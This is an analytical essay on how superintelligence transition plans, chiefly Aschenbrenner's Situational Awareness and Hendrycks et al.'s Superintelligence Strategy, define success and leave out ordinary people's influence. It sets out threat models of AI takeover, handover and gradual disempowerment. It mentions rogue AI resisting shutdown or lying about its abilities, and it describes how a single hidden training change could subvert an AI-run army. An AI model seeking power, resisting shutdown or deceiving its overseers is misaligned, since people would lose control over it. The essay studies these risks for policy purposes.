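# How published superintelligence transition plans define success and what their criteria leave out

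## What the plans are and how to read a success condition

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) says they will probably succeed in one to ten years. Since 2024, researchers, former laboratory staff, campaigners and AI developers have published transition plans, which set out what governments and companies should do as superintelligence approaches and arrives. Each plan has a success condition, which is what must be true, and by when, for the plan to count as having worked.

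Some plans state their success condition, but more often the reader has to infer it. The condition matters because most of the plans seem at first to guard against the same few dangers: AI systems seizing control, rivals stealing a model, and people using AI to do large-scale harm. A plan could avert all of these and still leave most people with no effective say in how their economy and government run. Whether the plan would then have succeeded depends on its success condition.

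### The documents

The earliest of the plans is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a 165-page series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. He argues that the democracies must keep their lead over China in the race to superintelligence, and expects the United States government to end up running its own AI project. *A Narrow Path* (October 2024), by Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, proposes laws and international institutions to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. ControlAI, the campaign group behind it, restates the aim in *Designing the DIP* as preventing superintelligence and keeping humanity in control.

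*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) borrows from nuclear policy. Under its plan, rival states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seizing AI dominance. They also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and build up their own economies and armies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a story with two endings about a race between a fictional American company and its Chinese rival. Several of the same people wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In that scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

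AI developers have their own documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a public Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, model behaviour and government policy.

These documents are plans in different senses. *AI 2027* is a forecast and calls itself "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its grim ending was finished first, and a second branch was then written to show a more hopeful way out as well. Strictly speaking, a forecast has no success condition, but the second ending shows what *AI 2027* counts as hopeful. A reader can examine that as a condition, as long as nobody mistakes it for a proposal. *AI 2040* is part recommendation and part forecast. It recommends the deal without expecting it to happen, then predicts what would follow if it did. The AI Futures Project's launch post calls *AI 2040* "the least bad plan we currently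 know of".

A company's risk policy sets terms on which the company continues its work, but doesn't describe a state of the world in which that work would be finished. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that matches levels of AI capability with precautions. For example, Anthropic undertakes to filter a model's outputs and control access to it once the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023 and 11 other companies have followed. Anthropic's roadmap is closer to a plan because its goals have dates, although Anthropic describes them as public goals and not as hard commitments.

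In *Plan A*, a follow-up to *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen (2026) complains that rival proposals tend to stay abstract so that they fit many possible futures, which leaves their trade-offs unexplored. The abstraction also makes their success conditions harder to find, because an author who never describes the years after the plan works never has to say who is in charge during them.

### What it means for alignment to succeed

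Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals, or follow the instructions, that its designers intend. Anyone asking what happens after alignment succeeds needs a fixed idea of success, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supplied one in a 2025 essay that opens the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

Carlsmith starts from two goals. The first, Safety, is to avoid a loss of control. An AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. Control is lost when this happens so widely, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs hold most of the power in the world and humans have been pushed aside or killed. This could happen without the AIs conspiring, since many systems with different aims could fight among themselves and still end up with all the power. The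 second goal, Benefits, is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as curing diseases or ending poverty.

Carlsmith considers alignment solved if people achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and become able to draw out those agents' main useful capabilities safely. He doesn't count every other outcome as a failure. People could avoid the problem by never building such agents, or handle it by building them but trusting them only with limited tasks such as mathematical research. He calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary.

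The definition is modest on purpose, and Carlsmith lists the stricter goals that he sets aside:

- being able to scale up safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build;
- doing so as fast as competitors who take no care at all;
- safety from loss of control for ever;
- safety from it even for the first few decades;
- AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection.

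So one developer could solve alignment while someone else's AI has already gone rogue. Carlsmith answers that safe, superintelligent help would then be available for the remaining problems, and that getting such help is his central concern.

Two more exclusions matter for ordinary people's influence. Benefits requires only that some humans *could* use superintelligence well, and Carlsmith accepts that a totalitarian regime using it mainly for bad ends would meet this condition. He also doesn't count voluntary transfers of power to AI as loss of control, even if AIs end up running civilisation. He grants that this could be bad, but complains that alignment researchers have too often confused it with the separate problem of AIs taking power that nobody meant them to have.

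Hendrycks and colleagues define "loss of control" more broadly than Carlsmith does. They include a gradual erosion, in which companies and armies pass decisions to AI one sensible step at a time until people cannot take them back. Two writers can therefore both promise to prevent loss of control and mean different things. Carlsmith's narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates the technical achievement from its political consequences. Alignment succeeds when the people running a superintelligent AI, whoever those people are, can get its main benefits without the AI seeking power that they did not intend it to have.

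Theft means a rival state or criminal group stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief needs to run a copy) or the methods for building it. Misuse means people using AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons. Four further terms describe ways control over a whole society could change hands.

| Term | Who ends up in control | How it happens |
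|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI systems | They seize control from people against their will |
| Power grab | One person or a small group | They use AI that they control to take power over everyone else |
| Handover | AI systems | People deliberately transfer final decisions to them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly nobody in particular | AI replaces people, step by step, in the roles that gave them leverage |

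Human influence is the ability of people in general, including those who do not run the AI, to change what their economy, state and culture do. Anything listed in the table could end it, and solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense deals only with the first row. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous nonplus, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, and still puts the chance of fewer than 25 people controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model that takes more gut estimates as inputs, so it is not a reliable measurement, but it shows how much danger someone can see even after alignment is solved.

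### Earlier accounts of success

In 2022 five writers posted six short success stories on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alignment turns out to be easy in one story, and the first powerful system is safe by luck in another. The rest depend on layers of technical and legal safeguards, on strict regulation after an AI crashes the stock market, on cooperation between the United States and China, or on a government project with a large lead. A commenter asked what would happen if the first aligned systems belonged to bad actors, or to well-meaning ones who didn't know what to do with them, and thought a full success story should answer this. One of the writers agreed but said that covering every problem would have made the post much longer.

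An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities climb very fast. Caleb Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* (2026) gives explicit criteria for a good plan. Parikh suggests that such a plan would develop powerful AI safely and securely, so that neither the systems nor their users cause a catastrophe. It would keep geopolitical instability low, with no nuclear war and no state close to seizing power. It would also make sure that people consider irreversible decisions carefully and that humanity "realises vast flourishing".

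Parikh then sorts plans into five types and asks when each could work:

- **Dominance:** one country pulls ahead and supervises everyone else. Its lead must be large, or AI easy to control, and it must eventually share the benefits. Parikh's example is *Situational Awareness*.
- **Relinquishment:** the main powers pause. They need clear triggers for stopping, a way to catch secret projects, and a safe way out of the pause.
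- **Immunization:** society builds up defences against AI-enabled attacks. Defence has to advance faster than attack, and progress has to be gradual enough to leave time for it.
- **Standardization:** an international inspectorate enforces common rules. Enforcement has to survive a sudden jump in one country's capabilities.
- **Coproduction:** several countries build AI jointly. No outsider can be far ahead, and no member can have a good opportunity to take over the project.

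Parikh sorts the five sketches by who builds AI and under what restraint. This sorting is useful for judging feasibility but less useful for the third criterion, because the decision-makers in the sketches are mostly governments and developers. Citizens appear mainly in the immunization sketch, where public education makes them harder to manipulate.

### Avoiding and attaining

Parikh's first two criteria are outcomes to avoid, and the third is an outcome to achieve. Judging whether a plan has avoided a catastrophe requires a time limit, because the catastrophe could still happen later. *A Narrow Path* sets a limit of 20 years. A criterion of avoidance can also be met when little changes. Carlsmith points out that humanity currently has Safety without Benefits.

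Conditions of attainment have the opposite weakness, in that they are easy to put in one inspiring phrase but hard to test. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, observes that almost no one has set out a positive vision of what comes after superintelligence. It warns against designing an ideal society, because past generations' utopias look dreadful to their descendants. It also warns against just fixing the most urgent problem each time, because that gives no way to rank many huge problems arriving at once. It proposes aiming instead for an intermediate state from which society can steer towards a very good future. Its provisional list of ingredients for that state includes very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of futures still open, and decision-making processes that help people realise what they value. This condition of attainment does not require anyone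 to know the final destination, though someone would still have to specify whose decisions count.

When a plan doesn't state its success condition, the best evidence is the measures it proposes, and a reader can ask what would go wrong without each one. Anthropic's roadmap has goals against the theft and sabotage of models, dangerous use, and models causing harm on their own, so its implied condition is to avoid those things. The point at which a plan stops is also evidence, as are an author's reasons for rejecting rival plans. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence partly because China would act before it was finished, so their own condition includes avoiding a clash between great powers.

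The next step is to suppose that every measure works and look for bad outcomes that could still happen. Authors may care about outcomes that their plans leave out. Anthropic states that its scaling policy covers catastrophic risks and that its other work addresses other harms, and Carlsmith narrows his definition to keep his series focused on technical matters. It is fairest to infer the weakest success condition that explains a plan's measures, and to attribute a stronger one to its authors only where they state it.

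### Four questions

Applied to any of the documents, the method comes down to four questions:

1. What must not happen?
2. What must be attained?
3. Where does the plan stop?
4. Who decides afterwards, and what keeps ordinary people's say effective?

The last has two halves because a formal right to decide can outlive the power to make the decision stick.

In an invented plan, a government adviser proposes that the state fund a single laboratory and guard its models like military secrets. The laboratory must prevent anyone from using them to make weapons. It may not release a superintelligent system until outside examiners have found it aligned. Businesses and ministries then get access, and the adviser writes that the country "enters an age of plenty".

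The plan aims to prevent theft, misuse and takeover, and it includes a measure against each. Its stated goal is plenty, but no measure produces plenty or distributes it. The measures deliver only an aligned system that some people can use, which is what Carlsmith calls Benefits. The plan ends on the day of release. Until then, the state, the laboratory and the examiners make the decisions. The adviser names nobody to make them afterwards, so by default they fall to whoever runs the system and whoever can get access to it.

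Fifteen years later, the country could be one where businesses employ hardly anyone, the laboratory's profits fund the government so that it no longer needs to tax wages, and ministers sign whatever the system drafts. Elections would still take place. Nobody would have stolen the model or built a weapon with it, and the AI would never have disobeyed. The adviser may well be appalled, but this outcome would meet the plan's condition for success.

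Suppose the adviser adds a clause requiring parliament to vote every year on whether to renew the system's licence. That answers the first half of the fourth question. The second half depends on whether parliament could vote no without causing serious harm once the hospitals and the power grid run on the system, and the adviser has proposed nothing to ensure this.

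## A lead over rival states as success: Situational Awareness

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a good outcome depends above all on how long a lead the democracies have over China. He calls for a lead of about two years. The United States and its allies would use that time to make superintelligence safe, and then use their position to settle terms with everyone else.

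### Why the lead has to be long

The argument starts with military power. A country with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, and Aschenbrenner expects them to make a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War, which roughly matched Iraq in numbers but had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give a country an equally lopsided advantage, even over a nuclear power, because better sensors could find the rival's submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles. He concedes that practical obstacles might slow this down.

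Theft could quickly erase the lead. Aschenbrenner points out in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* that a finished model is only a large file, and whoever copies it gets the benefit of all the money and work that went into it. He estimates that keeping the methods secret could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. If the race came down to construction, China might well win, since in ten years it has added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

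Aschenbrenner most fears that China will steal an AI that can do AI research just before an intelligence explosion, because China could then start its own. He wants data centres with no connection to outside networks, intensive vetting of researchers, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. He doubts that private companies could secure their AI against a determined state, which is one of his main reasons for wanting a government project.

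The lead would then give the United States time to work on alignment. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to safety research. If the lead were only two months, fear of China would keep it from pausing at all.

Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty to slow down would collapse, although it would be simpler. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued by comparison with nuclear arms control. Cutting arsenals from around 60,000 warheads to 10,000 was stable because a country that cheated and built some more would gain little, but a world with no warheads would be unstable because the first country to cheat would dominate. He thinks a superintelligence treaty would be unstable for the same reason, since a country that secretly raced ahead for three months might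 win outright.

Situational Awareness relies on the lead for both military advantage, which depends on how much more capable the American systems are, and alignment, which depends on how many months are available. Aschenbrenner says that in a fast intelligence explosion, AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a few months. A three-month lead might therefore be enough to win a war but leave no time to check that the AI was safe. Any months spent checking would also shrink the advantage that is supposed to persuade China to negotiate. Two years looks long enough for both, but he offers it as a round figure and doesn't derive it.

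### The deal

Once both sides can see that the United States will win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and promise not to interfere in China's affairs or attack it with superintelligence. In exchange, China and other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on technology with military uses. The offer is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join the American project itself and have some say over how it used its power.

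The period just before the offer is dangerous because a government that expects to lose for good has a strong incentive to bomb the winner's data centres while it still can. Patel raised this risk, along with the possibility that China would invade Taiwan, where the chips come from. Aschenbrenner agreed that the incentive would be enormous and said that the United States would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect the data centres, which he called "a terrible option". The plan therefore requires a period of deterrence, the subject of *Superintelligence Strategy*, before the settlement.

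### What would count as having worked

Aschenbrenner is clearest about the outcomes he wants to prevent. He doesn't want an authoritarian state to get superintelligence first or steal it, AI to escape control, or new weapons to spread to North Korea or terrorists. He also wants to prevent one kind of power grab, in which a company's chief executive uses AI to overthrow the government. In *IIIc. Superalignment* he writes that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk, and that he worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and lasting authoritarian rule.

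In *Situational Awareness*, success requires a lead over rival states, followed by a stable international order under American leadership in which liberal democracy survives. Alignment is a step toward that outcome. The paper describes it as the ability to give an AI reliable limits, such as telling the truth and obeying the law, and treats the choice of values as a separate problem. This definition resembles Carlsmith's in that the methods would work for whoever had them.

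The plan stops at about 2030. Its closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, predicts that the following decade will transform the world and create a new world order, but leaves this as "a story for another time". An earlier chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, uses the same phrase about the 2030s (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental work a person can). It also predicts factories run entirely by robots, economic growth of 30% a year or more, and superintelligent systems in charge of the army and the economy. Most people would find out during these years whether they still had any influence.

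The omission is stranger given the closing lines, where Aschenbrenner writes, "Soon, the AIs will be running the world." Until then, he thinks, the world's fate rests on the few hundred people who understand what is coming, and he hopes their "final stewardship" will bring honour to mankind. Taken literally, AIs running the world would mean that humans had handed over control. He may only mean that AI will do the work under human direction, but he doesn't say which.

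*Situational Awareness* puts the American government in charge. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading AI companies will have more or less merged into a national effort, perhaps as defence contractors. Congress would fund it, and the chapter suggests that the Senate should confirm its senior officials. Once the danger has passed, companies would develop civilian uses, much as Boeing built airliners with what it had learned from bombers. The chapter presents this mainly as a prediction of what will happen whether anyone likes it or not, but it can fairly be judged as a proposal because it also argues at length that a national project is the best option available.

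### Pluralism abroad and at home

Aschenbrenner cares about people's ability to change how they are governed. His great fear is a permanent dictatorship, because superintelligence could remove every threat that has brought dictators down in the past. His argument doesn't depend on American values being the best. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants people not only to survive the arrival of superintelligence but to live in a society that can experiment, let different ways of life compete, and correct its mistakes.

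His deal with China fits badly with this. If the United States promises to leave the Communist Party alone and shares the benefits of superintelligence, the Party might gain what it needs to rule for ever. The limits on military uses might rule out a robotic police force, but he doesn't say so. In the interview he says China's leaders would be free to "do what they want". The deal could succeed by its own criteria and still leave more than a billion people under the kind of regime he most fears.

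Within the United States, Situational Awareness favors relying on existing institutions because they have a longer record than the special arrangements AI companies set up to govern themselves. American courts, laws and elections have lasted for more than two centuries, through several technological revolutions. The armed forces could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power, but they don't, partly because generals refuse illegal orders. By contrast, it argues, the companies' arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

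### An army that doesn't need soldiers

The warning about dictators in Situational Awareness makes this trust harder to share. It says that a ruler with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police would face "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". The warning is about authoritarian states, but the robots would have the same effect in Washington. Situational Awareness also points out that the American military could seize power and doesn't, but that military is made up of people, many of whom would have to go along with a coup.

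Situational Awareness argues in a footnote that a chief executive could carry out a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. It uses this argument against private companies, but a government project would automate its staff too.

Aschenbrenner's answer, which he gave to Patel, is to program the AIs to follow the constitution, just as officers must refuse unlawful orders. An AI that reliably refused would be harder to bribe or frighten than a general, but this safeguard depends on whoever trains the AI. The methods he hopes for could produce an army loyal to the constitution or one loyal to the president, and the choice would belong to the same chain of command that the army might one day have to disobey. A plotter today has to win over many officers, but if the army ran on copies of one model, a single hidden change in its training might be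 enough. The plan would need firm rules about who may change the AI's instructions, and a way for outsiders to check that they are followed. Aschenbrenner supplies neither, though he calls the project's checks and balances a crucial open question that hardly anyone has worked on.

Situational Awareness expects Congress to have leverage over the project because the project will need trillions of dollars. That makes sense while the government is still building the data centres. But it also expects robot factories to build more robot factories, and an administration that owned some of those would need much less money from Congress. Congress would keep its legal power over spending, but that power would give it less leverage over the project.

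Patel pushed hardest on what would happen to everyone outside the project. He asked what leverage the rest of society would have once the government has its robot armies. Aschenbrenner replied that society has none today, because the government already has the biggest guns. Patel disagreed, saying that the government still wants people's capital. He then asked why companies with robot factories would sell anything to ordinary people, who would have nothing those companies needed. Aschenbrenner said this was a separate question about economic distribution and added, "I don't know. That'll be rough."

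Situational Awareness therefore doesn't answer the second half of the fourth question, about what keeps ordinary people's say effective. Elections, courts and free speech might be enough by themselves, but the essay's evidence for them is their record, all of which comes from a time when governments needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that nobody can use nuclear weapons to build the society they want, whereas an aligned superintelligence could build it for them. Presidents have had little to gain at home from misusing the nuclear arsenal, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they would behave with a tool that could win arguments, run ministries and watch opponents.

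### A national project with new oversight

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) accept most of Aschenbrenner's premises but reject his confidence in existing institutions. They work at the company Gladstone AI and spent a year asking more than 100 specialists how a national project could work. Like Aschenbrenner, they make a substantial lead over China the top priority, and they would gain it by locking down American laboratories and actively delaying Chinese progress. But they think the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

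Their success condition is correspondingly stronger. They state outright that a project will have failed, even if it achieves everything else, if the people in control use their power to undermine American ideals. They therefore want the chain of command in place before anyone needs it, with the ability to halt development if security, control of the AI or oversight itself starts to fail. Overseers should talk directly to the researchers, because some laboratories use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. Whistleblowers need legal protection. Once an AI becomes very persuasive, no team member should be allowed to consult it alone.

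Harris and Harris borrow from nuclear command but recognize the limits of the comparison. The operator of a nuclear weapon has few choices beyond where to aim and whether to fire, while someone instructing a superintelligence can ask for almost anything, so somebody would have to check the instructions. Harris and Harris leave it to the project's designers to decide who should do this and how many people should approve a major decision. They also admit that oversight takes time and that secrecy requires a small group, both of which make oversight harder. *Situational Awareness* has no comparable list of safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) addresses the same design problem and proposes seven safety features for a project under direct government control.

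Harris and Harris describe the risk to ordinary people most clearly when they discuss China. They write that with an automated economy, Xi Jinping could draw his tax revenue from machines, and the population would be "mostly dead weight". The same reasoning applies to an American government, which could also come to draw its revenue from machines, but their safeguards are mostly about stopping a few insiders from abusing the project. For everyone else, they propose an economic "offramp" that would eventually put the technology into the hands of "everyday Americans". This is a good aim, but they give no mechanism for achieving it. Even if citizens have excellent AI assistants, the government may still be able to do without their work and taxes.

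### Is it worth winning this way?

Patel mainly objects that the national-security approach could defeat its own purpose. He sees little point in beating China to prevent top-down authoritarian rule if doing so means putting the most important technology in history under top-down government control. He reminded Aschenbrenner that Britain entered the Second World War to protect Poland, and the war ended with the Soviet Union occupying half of Europe. He also argued that the United States couldn't easily reverse a nationalisation.

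Patel would prefer several competing companies. The government would help secure them and perhaps approve their largest training runs. AI would spread through ordinary businesses as it improved, so people outside the AI labs would own some of it before superintelligence arrived.

Aschenbrenner reasonably replies that the alternatives are worse. He expects only two or three companies to be able to afford the computers, and they would race one another with no time for safety while foreign spies copied their work. If one of them won, its chief executive would hold more power than the government and answer to no voters. An elected government under a written constitution looks better than that. He does want broad access eventually, and he told Patel that releasing models openly once they were about two years behind the best would be valuable, as long as defences could cope.

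The reply works well against a single dominant company, but less well against Patel's mixed arrangement, which already includes government security. It also depends on the emergency being short. Aschenbrenner's examples of military technology passing into civilian hands come from a period when governments and manufacturers needed workers and customers. Patel worries that they will no longer need them by the time this emergency ends.

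### How the assumptions look in late 2026

The forecast of AGI by 2027 has held up better than some early critics expected. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought it rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, from mid-2026, still marked the forecast as open, because AI had become strong at programming but had not yet shown it could carry out research from start to finish. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research.

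The American lead has held up less well. The scorecard puts the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max about three to six months behind the best American ones, at a fraction of the price, and it marks as wrong the claim that secret methods would give the United States a durable advantage. That is a little harsh, because Aschenbrenner said the advantage would last only if the laboratories protected their secrets, and he expected them to fail. But the scorecard also credits the Chinese models with real design innovations, so better security might not have preserved the lead. RAND, a research institute, adds that methods are far harder to contain than a model's weights, because a company can keep the weights in one guarded place, while its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

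The current lead of three to six months is much closer to the three-month lead that Aschenbrenner told Patel would be "incredibly dangerous" than to the one he asks for. A six-month pause for alignment would use it up, and China has no reason yet to accept a deal that assumes it has already lost. An American intelligence explosion could widen the gap in capability very quickly, but it wouldn't add time for safety work.

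The scorecard found that national security agencies were increasingly involved, but that there was no government project. Aschenbrenner's deadline of 2027 or 2028 hasn't passed. If he is right about the date, the government has at most two years to design a chain of command for superintelligence, and Harris and Harris warn that it won't be able to fix an excessive concentration of power afterwards.

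## Deterrence and non-proliferation as success: Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They agree with Aschenbrenner that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Unlike him, they argue that the United States should not race for a winning lead, because rivals would not let it build one unopposed and the attempt would invite sabotage or war. Their strategy has three parts (deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness), all with Cold War precedents.

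### One round of MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues call the first part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to wreck a rival's AI project before the rival can finish it. They think states are already roughly in this position, because the largest AI projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, that the data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax.

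Superintelligence Strategy aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Developers would also be most likely to lose control of the AIs during a recursion, since nobody would be supervising them closely.

Suppose an American company prepares to start one. Chinese intelligence notices unusual chip purchases, and a source inside the company reports that managers are taking human researchers off the main project. Beijing tells Washington privately that it regards this as a bid for dominance and asks to inspect the data centre. If the company carries on, Chinese agents might quietly corrupt a training run. China could then escalate to an open cyberattack on the data centre, then a missile strike, and finally threats against targets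 unrelated to AI. At each step Washington can halt the project or let inspectors in. If deterrence works, Washington foresees this and never lets the company start, and Beijing restrains its own companies for the same reason.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and would open their data centres to some form of inspection. They would build those data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could take as preparation for a breakout.

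### Terrorists, chips and national strength

Deterrence can't do much about terrorist groups because they have no data centres to threaten, so for them Superintelligence Strategy relies on non-proliferation. It calls for tracking advanced chips much as governments track fissile material, and for guarding model weights against theft. Companies would have incentives to build safeguards that block dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. The aim is to prevent engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure. China and the United States could both support this, since neither wants terrorists to get expert help with virology from AI.

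Competitiveness is meant to keep a country from growing weak or dependent in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make high-end chips at home, because a war over Taiwan could cut off its main supply. They also want it to bring AI into its armed forces, pass laws on what AI agents may do, and maintain political stability as automation spreads.

Parts of the strategy conflict with each other. MAIM depends on each side's project staying visible and vulnerable, but a laboratory that secures its model weights against criminals also makes foreign spying harder. Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile chip supply chain among the weaknesses that make sabotage possible, and making chips at home would remove some of that weakness. A government could try to secure its models against terrorists while leaving its data centres exposed to China, but it would have to justify that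 exposure to its own military.

### Knowing when someone has crossed the line

A deterrent threat needs a trigger that both sides understand and that the threatening side can detect. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that nuclear deterrence meets these requirements and MAIM doesn't. Everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, and early-warning systems can detect one. But AI research advances in small steps, and a developer can automate a little more of it each month without doing anything that obviously justifies an attack. Developers are already automating research this way, and it is hard to name the date on which a rival should have objected.

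*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI also doubts that general progress can be separated from dangerous progress, since a model that gets better at ordinary programming will usually get better at AI research too.

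Hidden or misread projects make this worse. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking it for a rush to superintelligence. Analysts could just as easily miss a real rush, because a better algorithm is harder to see than chips or data centres. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than they expected.

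Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified the threshold, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Governments could make the red lines clearer through regular talks and inspections.

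The grid example supports the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* less than it is meant to. An attack on the grid would be obvious because the lights would go out, and the ambiguity is about how the United States would respond. With a recursion, a rival may not know whether the forbidden act has happened. The paper's claim about timing is a better answer, but it depends on a forecast that nobody can yet test.

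### Whether sabotage would stop anything

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down. In a nuclear standoff, striking first pays only if victory is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from acting. With invented values of 1 for I and 100 for D, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if victory is worth more than about 12. With a 10% chance, victory has to be worth more than 910. Well-protected weapons therefore make it safe for both sides to wait.

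Superintelligence Strategy argues that a state cannot safely wait while a rival races to build AGI. If the rival builds it first, it would dominate the state in every field and leave it unable to retaliate. If the rival fails to align its AGI, the disaster would harm both states.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently, and say that critics shouldn't judge it as a form of retaliation because it is supposed to stop the project in advance. The plan therefore depends heavily on sabotage working well, which MIRI doubts. Developers who find that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, the best-known attempt to destroy machinery with code, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. *Refining MAIM* also reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged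 each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. The games had few players, so they are weak evidence, but there isn't much better evidence to the contrary.

RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues make a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try to complete it. To deter that state, a rival would have to threaten something beyond the project, such as the country's economy or armed forces. MIRI warns that this kind of threat is much more likely to escalate.

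Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would show everyone else its intentions. This is a sensible defence of sabotage as a policy, but it lowers the standard for success. The plan was originally meant to deter anyone from making a bid for dominance. Under the weaker version, someone might still make one, and the others would get some delay and a clear warning.

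### When the threat leads to a war

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can deter sabotage too. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders planning to hack an American data centre would have to consider that possibility, and they might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computer research, especially while many politicians still think of superintelligence as science fiction. They don't find this very reassuring, because the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence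 explosion. MAIM could therefore fail to restrain anyone in the early years, when leaders don't take the threat seriously, and then become extremely dangerous once they do.

Arnold's AI Frontiers essay describes how a crisis might start. Each government fears that seeming close to superintelligence will lead the other to attack, and each knows the other has the same fear. Attacking first begins to look prudent even if neither side is close.

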